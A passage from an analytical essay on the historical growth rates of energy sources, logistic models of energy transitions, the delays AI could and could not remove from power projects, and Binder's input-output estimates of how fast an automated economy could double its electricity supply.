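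| World oil | 30 million barrels in 1880 (0.17 EJ) | 7.2% | 92 | The 1973 price shock, which cut growth in demand |
| American electricity | 57 TWh in 1920 (0.2 EJ) | 6.9% | 50 | Power plants stopped getting cheaper, fuel prices rose and demand slowed |
| French nuclear power | 61 TWh in 1980 (0.2 EJ) | 17.8% | 10 | Too little demand for more reactors |
| Chinese electricity | 1,356 TWh in 2000 (4.9 EJ) | 12.0% | 10 | Slower growth in industrial demand; still growing |
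| World solar power | about 1 TWh in 2000 (0.004 EJ) | 37% | 25 | Midday surpluses, storage and grids; still growing |
| Large AI data centres | about 1.7 GW in 2024 (0.05 EJ a year at full power) | 216% | 2 | Grid connections, turbines, transformers and chips; still growing |

The growth rates are averages over at least ten years, except for AI data centres, which have only a two-year record and use energy rather than supply it. The figures in exajoules measure coal and oil by their heat content, and electricity by the electrical energy produced.

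### What the expansions have in common

Percentage growth usually slows as a source gets larger. American electricity use grew by 15% a year in the 1900s and 7% in the 1960s, and solar growth fell from 52% a year to 27% after 2015. In 2009 two Shell analysts, Kramer and Haigh, turned this pattern into a rule, summarised in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016). Under this rule, a new energy technology grows by about 26% a year for two decades, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. Its growth rate then falls steadily until its share settles.

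Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020) quotes the climate researcher Glen Peters, who disputed the second part of the rule. He argued that older sources, apart from nuclear power, are still growing exponentially, but more slowly because other sources crowd them out. Oil's history supports his argument. Oil reached about 1% of the world's energy around 1890 and then grew by 7% a year for eighty years. Solar power passed 1% around 2019 if measured by the substitution method, or in 2023 if counted as electricity, and its output still grew by 30% in 2025. The drop in Chinese installations in 2026 may be the start of the slowdown that Kramer and Haigh expected.

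New energy sources have mostly added to old ones, though French nuclear power did replace other fuels. The world burned record amounts of coal and oil in 2023, and more biomass than it did one or two centuries ago (Wayth 2024, *Lessons from previous energy transitions*). Fossil fuels supplied 89.8% of commercial energy in 2000 and 90.5% in 2018 (Smil 2020, *Energy Transitions*). Their share has since fallen to 86%, counted in roughly the same way.

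Growth in oil, American electricity and French nuclear power slowed when customers wanted less than producers had planned for, while plenty of fuel remained. Solar farms face a similar problem at midday. In 2020, Texas electricity at 1 pm was worth 93% as much as in the most expensive hour, but by 2025 it was worth only 39% as much, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Demand from AI data centres, unusually, is running ahead of supply. As long as their owners keep spending, weak demand won't limit growth as it did in most earlier expansions.

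### S-shaped growth

The usual model for growth that slows with size is the logistic curve, which comes from population biology. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies it to power technologies. If N is the size of a source, r its early growth rate and K its ceiling, then

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

The growth rate at any moment is therefore r × (1 − N/K). If r is 10% a year, the source grows by nearly 10% when it is tiny, by 5% at half its ceiling and by 1% at nine-tenths of it. A graph of its size over time looks like a stretched S.

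In 1977 the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti used this curve to describe how energy sources replace one another. He worked with each source's share of the world market, F. A share that follows a logistic curve up to 100% satisfies

ln(F / (1 − F)) = r × (t − t₀)

where t₀ is the year in which it reaches 50%. Plotted this way, the curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend into the future. According to Ringsmuth (2013), in *Multiscale analysis and optimisation of photosynthetic solar energy systems*, the pattern held from 1850 to 1970 through wars, booms and depressions. Each new source took almost a century to go from 1% to 50%, which implies that r was only about 4.6% a year.

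After 1970, Marchetti's lines no longer fitted the data. Coal and oil kept larger shares than he had projected, while gas and nuclear power gained share more slowly. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, traces the first deviations, in coal and gas, to the mid-1960s. Supporters of the model expected the deviations to disappear, and some researchers were still using it unchanged in 2002. Modis concludes that the model is "unquestionably no longer valid". Marchetti thought that nobody could influence the pattern, but Smil argued that many forces began to reshape the energy system after 1973.

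Modis tried to fix the method by pairing coal with oil, and gas with hydropower. Using data up to early 2018, he forecast that wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and waste together would supply about 9.6 EJ in 2025. Solar alone supplied about 25 EJ that year, as counted by the substitution method, which his data source used at the time of his forecast. His separate forecast for solar, which used data up to 2020, was almost exactly right for 2025. A logistic forecast can depend heavily on which years of data it includes, especially for a young source, because its ceiling is hard to estimate from early growth.

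Steady progress along a logistic curve can also look like acceleration. Wayth points out that renewables in Britain took around five years to rise from 1% to 2%, but rose from 31% to 45% in a more recent five years. The logistic growth rate, r, was about 14% a year in the earlier period and 12% in the later one, so Britain was not moving along the curve any faster.

Mercure (2012), in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, explains why industries might follow such curves. An industry reinvests part of its income, so the number of units it can build each year is proportional to the number already operating. In a market of fixed size it can sell new units only as old ones wear out. With two competing technologies, the share S of the new one then follows

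dS/dt = S × (1 − S) / T

where T depends on how quickly the industry can expand and how long the old equipment lasts.

The lifetime of old equipment limits growth even if building becomes very fast. If power plants last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of them retire each year. World electricity demand grew by 2.8% in 2025. Together, retirements and new demand would let new plants take over 5.3% of the market each year, or about 1,700 TWh, without early closures. Solar output grew by 636 TWh in 2025, so its growth could speed up before reaching this limit. Growing by much more than 1,700 TWh a year would require early closures or a jump in demand.

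### Whether energy transitions take generations

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian energy scholar, argues that energy transitions are slow by nature and expects the current one to be a "gradual, multidecadal, inter-generation process". The world produced over 8 billion tonnes of coal and nearly 4.5 billion tonnes of oil in 2018, and it has ships, furnaces and boilers designed to burn them. Making cement, steel, plastics and ammonia takes at least 15% of the world's primary energy, and when he wrote, companies had no affordable commercial way to make these materials without fossil carbon.

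Smil's historical evidence is strong. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) cites his finding that coal reached a quarter of world energy supply in 1871, more than 500 years after commercial mining began in England. Oil reached a quarter in 1953, about nine decades after Drake's well. But most of this evidence is about one energy source replacing another. A country that only wants more energy does not have to retire its old furnaces first, so total supply could grow faster than these transitions suggest.

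Grubler and colleagues say much of the delay comes at the beginning, while companies test a technology, improve it and find its first customers. They cite a study by Bento and Wilson of 16 energy technologies, which took an average of 22 years to go from the first regular sales to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. Nuclear power plants, jet aircraft and a new method of oil refining got through this phase relatively quickly. All three grew out of the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions. Like those buyers, the owners of AI data centres are willing to pay for speed.

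Changes also take longer when more things have to change together. In the United States, diesel and electric locomotives took 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of the work once done by steam. By the same measure, the railway network took 54 years to grow, and transport infrastructure as a whole took 80. Even with a planned economy, the Soviet Union took 13 years to replace steam locomotives and 80 years to build its transport infrastructure.

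Sovacool collected ten cases that went much faster, taking between 1 and 16 years to rise from 1% to 25% of a market. He notes that they affected almost a billion people, but more than four-fifths of those people were affected by new cooking stoves in China and Indonesia. Other cases involved lighting, air conditioning and cars. These cases show that people can adopt new equipment quickly, but they are weak evidence about how fast energy supply can grow.

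Kuwait and the Netherlands are better evidence. Kuwait's oil output grew by an average of 60% a year, from 5.9 million barrels in 1946 to 398.5 million (about 2.3 EJ) in 1955. Dutch natural gas rose from 5% of national energy supply at the end of 1965 to 50% in 1971, which would have required growth of 47% a year even if total supply had stayed flat. Both countries had a giant field, a small population and buyers who already used fuel. France is also on Sovacool's list, but its entry contains errors. It gives 11 years for a transition dated 1974 to 1982, and 72.8 million people affected in a country of about 55 million.

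Grubler and colleagues replied that Sovacool was comparing unlike things. His fastest case, cars in Brazil that can run on petrol or ethanol, is based on new-car sales. Such cars made up 90% of sales in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010. Similarly, every new American car had a catalytic converter within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one. Energy supply depends on all the equipment in use, so a jump in sales can exaggerate how fast supply is changing.

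They also objected that Sovacool measured only to 25%, when earlier studies usually measured to 50%, and said this halved his times. But on the logistic curve they use, going from 1% to 50% takes only 31% longer than going from 1% to 25% (ln(99)/r years compared with ln(33)/r). Leaving out Kuwait and Brazil, as they do, his cases would take about 4 to 21 years to reach 50%, compared with the 6 to 32 they calculate. Both ranges are well below the 47 to 69 years in the European examples they use for comparison.

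The choice of starting date matters far more. The table below shows how long four transitions took to reach about a quarter of their markets, counted from different starting dates.

| Transition | Early starting point | Years | Late starting point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American oil | Drake's well, 1859 | 66 | 2.4% of supply, 1900 | 25 |
| French nuclear power | Atomic Energy Commission, 1945 | 35 | Messmer's announcement, 1974 | 6 |
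| American air conditioning | First modern system, 1902 | 61 | Cheap window units, 1947 | 16 |
| Flexible-fuel cars in Brazil, share of sales | First ethanol engine, 1920s | over 80 | Government incentives, 2003–2004 | about 1 |

Sovacool accepts that both sides are partly right, and that analysts often fail to explain their choice of dates. Sovacool and Geels (2016) reply to critics in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, again distinguishing between different parts of the energy system and between local and global change. Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that several transitions are now speeding up in *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions*.

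The right starting point for estimating growth over the next decade or two depends on the technology. Solar panels, batteries and gas turbines are past their slow early years and are already made in large numbers. A new kind of reactor is not, so the longer times are a better guide to how soon it could supply much energy. AI might shorten the early phase by speeding up research and design, but companies would still have to build the first few plants and find out what goes wrong.

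### Four kinds of delay

Adoption curves show how long an expansion took, but not what delayed it. A single power project has four kinds of delay: thinking work (such as design, engineering studies and permit documents), physical work on the site, equipment supply (waiting for factories to deliver parts), and consent (waiting for regulators, landowners, neighbours and business partners to agree).

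AI should help most with thinking work, and grid studies provide some early evidence. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, reported in 2025 that software from Pearl Street Technologies needed only ten days to reproduce a study that originally took nearly two years. The software mainly automates engineering calculations and does not depend on the language models behind the AI boom. The test also repeated a finished study, so engineers had already collected much of the data. In a live queue, developers would still need time to decide whether to pay for upgrades. But if one of them withdrew and a new study was needed, it would delay the others much less if it took only ten days.

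Other grid operators have announced plans but no measured savings. PJM and Google said in April 2025 that they would develop AI tools for handling connection requests. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central United States, and Hitachi set a goal of cutting study times by 80%.

Reactor developers must write thousands of pages to get a licence. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, announced an AI tool that assembles safety reports from existing engineering documents for people to check. The announcement did not show that any reactor had been licensed sooner, and developers would still have to do the tests and safety analysis. AI might help more by finding design mistakes before construction begins, since redesign caused much of the delay in the later French reactors.

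Robots can already do some of the physical work. In 2024 the American power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts solar panels into place, and said it could halve the time and cost of installing them. AES's claim covers only this step, and crews still have to prepare the ground, drive the posts and connect the wiring. If mounting panels takes six months of a year-long project, halving that time saves three months.

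Better software does little to increase equipment supply in the short run. Turbine makers know how to build more factories, but they fear that orders will collapse again. A fast expansion makes a collapse likely, because the equipment lasts for decades and few customers need replacements soon. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) finds this pattern in nuclear power, whose world capacity has barely grown since the 1990s. Its model produces a surge in construction, then a slump and smaller waves. France was adding 4.8 GW of reactors a year in the 1980s. If reactors last 50 years, replacing a fleet of about 57 GW takes only 1.1 GW a year, so suppliers that had expanded for the boom would lose more than three-quarters of their orders.

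AI could help factories run better or find substitutes for scarce parts. It could also make demand forecasts more reliable, which would reduce the risk of expanding. But a manufacturer may trust a long-term contract, which customers can already offer, more than a better forecast.

Consent is harder to speed up with AI because people are deciding what they want, and they may reasonably refuse. Software can summarise public comments or suggest a route that affects fewer homes, but governments can make a bigger difference by changing the rules. In May 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. France and China built quickly partly because opponents had few ways to stop a project, an approach many other countries would not want to copy.

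AI could even make some waits longer. Developers already file many connection requests that they later withdraw, and AI would make it cheaper to prepare more of them. Opponents could also use it to write longer objections easily. Grid operators and regulators would need to speed up reviews, or charge more for applications, to keep waiting times from growing.

### A five-year project without the thinking work

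The example below is a solar farm that takes five years from first design to first electricity. It uses the median of 34 months for the grid study and agreement. The split of those months between thinking work and consent is an assumption, as are the other times.

| Step | Kind of delay | Months now | Months without thinking work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site and designing the farm | Thinking work | 4 | 0 |
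| Engineering studies for the grid connection | Thinking work | 20 | 0 |
| Deposits, negotiations and the grid agreement | Consent | 14 | 14 |
| Waiting for equipment before construction | Equipment supply | 10 | 10 |
| Building and connecting the farm | Physical work | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | 60 | 36 |

Even if AI did all the thinking work instantly and without mistakes, the project would still take three years. If thinking work takes up a fraction p of the schedule, removing it makes a project 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Here p is 40%, so the project would go 1.67 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require thinking work to take up 90% of the schedule.

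Local permits don't appear in the table because the developer seeks them during the grid study. Suppose public hearings and the permit decision take 12 months. If all 34 months of the grid process were thinking work, removing them would make the permit the longest wait. The project would then take 12 + 10 + 12 = 34 months, only two months less than before.

Faster construction might not help this farm either. If the developer orders a transformer after signing the grid agreement and it takes 22 months to arrive, construction can start ten months after the order and still finish by the time the transformer arrives. Robots that halved the construction time would only let crews start later. The developer could order the transformer before signing, but would risk paying for it and not getting a grid connection.

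AI could save even less time on a gas plant. If the turbines take three and a half years to arrive and the plant needs another year to finish, it cannot open in less than four and a half years, so removing all the thinking work from a five-year schedule would save at most six months. AI could save more time on a large reactor. Physical work probably took less than half of the construction time at Flamanville, although AI could have saved only some of the rest.

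Shorter projects also do not necessarily raise the long-run growth rate. Suppose a country finishes 50 GW of power plants a year and AI takes two years off every project. About 100 GW would be finished early, but after that the country would again finish only as many plants each year as its factories, crews and customers allowed. The yearly total would stay higher only if slow studies had been limiting it, as they may be in the United States.

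## How fast energy supply could double if machines did all the work

Several researchers have calculated how fast an economy could grow if machines did the physical work as well as the thinking. Robots could then build the factories that make more robots, and a shortage of workers, which held back British coal mining, would no longer limit growth. The researchers find that such an economy, once well established, could double about once a year, but that the first doubling of American electricity supply would take four or five years. They all assume full automation and do not predict when it might arrive.

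### Directed workers, then robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, begins with a period in which AI can do office work but robots cannot yet do manual work. People would still do the lifting, wiring and welding, while AI watched through cameras and told each of them what to do next. The two authors multiply three gains. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and AI could bring most people up to that level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Former office workers could also double the number of people doing physical work. Together that gives

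2 × 3 × 2 = 12

which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output. In a short online summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this could happen within a few years.

These gains probably overlap, since a good firm is productive partly because it has good workers. The factor of three for better management also looks high. Damon Binder, whose calculation comes next, uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks better management, research and training could close only about a third of that gap, which implies a gain of less than 20%.

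Even if the tenfold gain were real, it would not carry over to energy supply. Doubling the staff of a power station does not double its output, and a solar farm has hardly any staff. Directed workers could build new plants faster, but only if they had far more turbines, panels and transformers to install.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers, including those who build robots. Forethought gives two rough estimates of how fast robots and factories could then double in number. One compares factories' yearly output with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital (printed as "billions" in the note). If all that output were new capital, the capital stock would double in about two years. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of production, which lengthens the estimate. But automated factories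 could run day and night, and AI managers could make them 2 to 4 times as productive, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.

The weakness of this method is that many of those factories make food, medicines and other goods that cannot build anything. The factories also cannot keep doubling unless the mines and power stations that supply them double too.

The other estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times the hours, and with good direction it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. That price is based on existing factories, whose owners spread the cost of building them over about ten years, but robots that doubled every few months would need new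 factories within weeks. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then cuts it to about one year because AI would do the design and management almost for free. These adjustments are guesses, and the note gives this method less weight.

The note also gives inconsistent doubling times, around a year in the main text and a few years in an appendix. It cites as precedents solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years. But those industries grew inside a much larger economy that supplied their materials and power. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, and robots are only a small part of what would have to double. Davidson and Hadshar rightly call their work a rough research note.

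### How fast an economy can copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a short version of a longer online series, Binder (2026) tried to count the rest. He has a doctorate in physics and studies risks from biology and AI at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He used input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

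An economy with only two industries shows how the calculation works. Suppose robots do all the work, and machine factories need $1 of installed machines and 10 cents of electricity a year to produce $1 of machines a year. Power stations need $6 of installed machines to produce $1 of electricity a year. An economy that makes $100 of machines a year then looks like this:

| Industry | Yearly output | Machines installed |
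|---|---|---|
| Machine factories | $100 | $100 |
| Power stations | $10 | $60 |
| Both | | $160 |

If every new machine goes into expansion, and starts producing at once, the stock grows at a rate of

100 ÷ 160 = 0.625 a year

This is the maximum reinvestment growth rate, because no other mix of the two industries could sustain faster growth. Growth compounds continuously, so output doubles in ln 2 / g, or about 1.1 years, and rises by 87% in a year. If 5% of the machines wore out each year, $8 of the $100 would go to replacing them and the rate would fall to 0.575 per year.

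Power stations use $37.50 worth of every $100 of new machines, although they produce only a tenth as much as the factories. If power stations needed $12 of machines per dollar of output, the growth rate would fall from 0.625 to 0.45.

For hundreds of industries the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the goods each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. A computer then finds the growth rate g at which every industry can expand together and nothing goes to consumers.

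In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of his series, Binder solves this for 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. The table below adds his assumptions one at a time. Running day and night still allows for normal stops for repairs and cooling.

| What the calculation adds | Growth per year, plants used as now | Growth per year, plants running day and night | Doubling time, running day and night |
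|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Goods for people to consume | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

In this calculation, robots and computers cost little compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would save that much in about six weeks. One computer server, costing about $425,000 with its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. If robots cost ten times as much, and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the economy would still double in 18 months.

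Construction delays matter more, because materials in an unfinished building produce nothing. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures. Because builders install some materials near the end, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a year of construction. A year is reasonable for factories and solar farms but short for a coal plant and far too short for a nuclear reactor. If structures took four years to build, growth would be 0.48 instead of 0.66, before allowing for higher mining costs.

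The last row depends on how people in such an economy would weigh consumption now against consumption later, which nobody knows. As a simpler guide, Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

Growth is much slower today because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. Investing much more would raise growth only briefly, because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. Full automation removes that limit, and Binder's high growth rates all result from its removal.

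### Why the first doubling takes longer

A growth rate of 0.79 applies only to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output today to 17.1% of output in the fastest-growing economy, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

Binder uses a simple formula to estimate how long the change would take. Suppose investors put a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output, Y, into a new automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g, so its capital K changes by

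dK/dt = gK + fY

Starting from nothing, after t years it reaches

K = (fY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, the new sector produces K/k a year. Total output has doubled when K/k equals Y, and solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

Take g as 0.59, the rate with construction delays, and k as 3, a round figure for the United States. If f is 13%, about the share of American output that now goes into buildings and equipment, then

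T = ln(1 + 0.59 × 3 / 0.13) / 0.59 ≈ 4.5 years

After one year the new sector produces only 6% as much as the old economy, and after three years 36%. But by the time it matches the old economy's output, it is growing by 80% a year, and total output doubles again 1.8 years later.

The initial investment, f, has a weak effect on T because it is inside the logarithm. Cutting f from 13% to 0.1% raises T only to about 13 years. But 13% is too optimistic. Most of that money now replaces things that wear out, so putting all of it into the automated sector would shrink the old economy, which the formula holds constant. If investors could spare only 3%, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

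The second part of Binder's series replaces this formula with a model of 71 American industries. An imaginary planner decides every year how much of each industry's output to invest and where, while people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. Machinery and basic metals double within months, because their output is small today and the planner can stop sending it to less urgent uses. Utilities are the slowest of the key industries. With plants running day and night, no construction delays and no limit on reinvestment, their output takes 2.4 years to double. With delays and consumption it takes longer:

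| Most that the economy can reinvest | Construction delay | First doubling of utilities | Average growth per year | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 31% | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 17% | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 13% | 2.6 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 14% | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | 11% | More than 3.3 years |

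Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Reinvesting half of all output would be extreme for the United States, but China has invested around 40% of its national income for two decades. Reinvesting more than about 70% would not shorten the doubling time, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster.

Energy comes last for two reasons. A power system needs an unusual amount of capital, about $7.60 for each dollar of yearly output in Binder's American data. It is also already large, and homes, offices and factories are using its output. The planner can switch a machinery plant from lawnmowers to robots, but a power station already makes electricity, so much more electricity can come only from running plants harder or building new ones. Tearing down surplus buildings for parts would save a few months at most.

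In American statistics, the utilities industry covers electricity, natural gas distribution and water, but not oil wells, coal mines or refineries. Binder uses it as a measure of all energy production, but his result is best read as an estimate for electricity. He describes it that way in the short version, with one doubling in about four years and another in two more.

### Older methods and cheaper machines

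The estimates so far assume that the robots use the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder lets them use other methods that exist or once existed, and finds a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year. At that rate, the economy would double every four to eight months.

Binder is most confident about removing what only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Together with shorter construction delays, that change gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling in nine and a half months. He then adds better management, methods that use more labour and less machinery, and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because for nearly all its useful life it is a tiny part of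 the capital stock. All the changes together give 1.28, or a doubling in six and a half months. The extra labour in this estimate comes from robots that cost about 8% of today's wages, and Binder warns that the evidence on how companies switch between labour and machinery comes from much smaller changes in wages.

The fastest results come from old American input-output tables. Companies in 1947 used more workers and less equipment to make a ton of steel, so with cheap robots the old methods could be better. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Binder found 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades and used a computer to pick the cheapest method for each. Combined with the other changes, this gives growth of 1.69 to 1.84 a year, or a doubling in about four and a half to five months. The comparison is fairly reliable for electricity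 and aluminium, but much less so for machinery, where he has to compare inflation-adjusted dollar values.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If capital produces its own value a times a year, and new capital takes τ years to start work, growth satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

A half-year delay cuts an economy's growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59, a loss of a quarter, or from 2 to 1.13, a loss of over 40%. Better methods therefore add less and less to growth unless builders also get faster.

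These rates describe an economy that has already finished changing, and they leave out consumption, so they don't estimate how soon energy supply would first double. In the simple formula above, raising g from 0.59 to 1.28 shortens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 2.7, not to six months. Binder leaves new technology to a fourth part, on physical limits.

### Whether machines could do all the work

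Binder's premise is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost. He thinks AGI could also control robots, and that the hardware is good enough, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades. He also says current AI is not close to AGI. His calculation estimates what would follow from full automation, but gives no evidence about whether it will happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on a discussion forum made the same criticism, that the series shows fast growth is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

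Most economists expect much less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that it would add about 1% to American output over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15% on 5% of all work, the gain is 0.75%. Binder replies that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level for a decade. This criticism is fair, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but it does not show that full automation is near. The main difference between the two estimates is how much work machines are expected to do.

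Standard growth theory gives Binder some support. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that if AI can replace workers, then labour, capital and research can all grow along with the economy, and growth speeds up. Epoch calls this strong but not conclusive evidence, because other bottlenecks might limit growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3% growth a year, so much higher rates are implausible. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since none of those countries could manufacture workers, but it does show that growth can slow for many reasons, even in countries that try hard to raise it.

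A more specific objection is that some tasks will resist automation and set the pace for everything else. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, covers this along with regulation and slow adoption. If people must still do a fraction s of all tasks, and workers can move freely into them, output can grow by a factor of

1 / s

before the supply of people runs out. Binder gives the example of one task in 20, which would allow growth of 20 times. By this reasoning, a single doubling would need machines to do only half of all tasks.

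The reasoning holds better for the economy as a whole than for any one industry. An accountant who loses her job would need years of training to repair high-voltage lines. If line repair were hard to automate, the number of trained crews would limit the grid even with millions of people looking for work. But these shortages would probably ease over five or ten years, so they are more likely to slow growth at the start than to limit it permanently.

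### Chips, permits and customers

Robots need computer chips, and chip factories are among the slowest and most complicated factories to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that chip production has the longest delays of any part of the cycle in which AI improves AI. When a reader raised this, Binder replied that chips are too small a share of total capital to hold back the economy much, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more factories at once. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that one of his broader industry categories could hide a bottleneck.

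By his own figures, the chips and electricity needed depend heavily on how much computing it takes to replace each worker. If one server could replace 130 workers, replacing 100 million would take about 770,000 servers drawing 9 GW, less than a third of the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. But the figure of 130 rests on an estimate of human brain performance that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, the servers would need over 900 GW, about 70% of American generating capacity, and chips and electricity would both be serious bottlenecks.

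Permits could cause a longer delay. Binder's half-year delay excludes the time before construction starts, such as the 34 months that an American grid study and agreement typically take. Waiting for a permit wastes less than slow construction does, because no equipment sits idle. But if every new plant had to wait 34 months before construction, the first doubling would take about seven years instead of 4.3, which means growth of around 10% a year. Projects already in the queue could open sooner, and AI could shorten the studies.

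Binder thinks regulation would slow growth but could not stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be so profitable that a state or country that refused it would fall behind its neighbours. The podcast notes for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* also list his claim that competition makes restraint unstable. A small example is xAI putting turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since most rich countries slowed or stopped building reactors after the 1980s, and fear of falling behind France did not change their minds, though reactors were also much less profitable than Binder expects robots to be. Competition is a good reason to think that somebody would build quickly, but not that any particular country would, and this matters for electricity because a grid has to run where its customers live.

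Weak demand has often slowed growth, so all this output would need buyers. For the first few doublings, the main buyers would be the owners of other machines, because in the fastest-growing economy nearly everything goes into new factories, mines and power stations. Binder also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Governments might also buy a great deal for military reasons. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's production after two years.

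Investors might still hold back. Binder expects goods to become rapidly cheaper as machines make more machines, so anyone who built a power station would soon compete with cheaper ones and would have to earn back the cost within a year or two. A much milder version of this fear held back Texan oil companies in 2026. The planner in Binder's model ignores prices, and the model has no households that lose their wages to robots. High returns would attract a lot of money, as they have for AI data centres, but private companies would probably invest less steadily than a planner would.

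### How far to trust the data

Binder's figures come mainly from the United States. As a check, he used coarser data to repeat the basic calculation for 18 rich countries, and found similar rates after excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures looked unreliable. The rate for the United States was 0.54 with the coarser data, compared with 0.61 in his main calculation. He could not find reliable data for China, but he expects growth there to be faster because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

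The government reports capital for about 70 groups of industries rather than for each of the 398, so Binder gives every industry in a group the same capital per dollar of output. A turbine factory, for example, gets the same figure as other machinery makers. The tables also show average costs, but the next power station may cost more than the average one if the best sites are taken.

The series appeared online, apparently without peer review. Binder says AI models helped with all of it and wrote much of the appendices. In May 2026 he lowered the growth rates somewhat after revising his figures for robots and computing. The calculation is standard, and other economists could check it from public data. Errors in the delays, the share reinvested or the computing needed per worker would change the result much more than errors in the tables.

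### Compared with past expansions

A doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. The table below compares some of the fastest expansions on record with Binder's result for the United States, which assumes that half of output is available for reinvestment and a half-year delay.

| Expansion | Starting size | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American electricity, 1940–1944 | 182 TWh | 11.8% | 6.2 years |
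| Chinese electricity, 2000–2010 | 1,356 TWh | 12.0% | 6.1 years |
| French nuclear power, 1980–1990 | 61 TWh | 17.8% | 4.2 years |
| American electricity, first automated doubling | about 4,400 TWh | 17% | 4.3 years |
| American electricity, second automated doubling | about 8,800 TWh | 35% | 2.3 years |

French nuclear power grew just as fast, but partly by replacing other fuels. Solar power and Kuwaiti oil grew faster still, but from a very small base. The closest precedent is China, whose whole power system doubled in about six years while people did the work. Binder's first doubling would be about one and a half times as fast, in a system already three times as large as China's was in 2000. No large power system has grown nearly as fast as his second doubling would require.

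The absolute increases would be further from historical experience than the percentage growth rates. Doubling American electricity supply in 4.3 years would mean adding about 1,000 TWh a year. China, with four times as many people, has added 590 TWh a year since 2020. Per person, the American increase would be around four times what French nuclear power added in its best year. Doubling the world's energy supply in four years would mean adding an average of 150 EJ a year, 27 times what oil added each year in the decade before 1973.

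China would have a head start on the United States because it already has much more of the heavy industry that Americans would spend the first few years building.

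## The physical limits on energy growth

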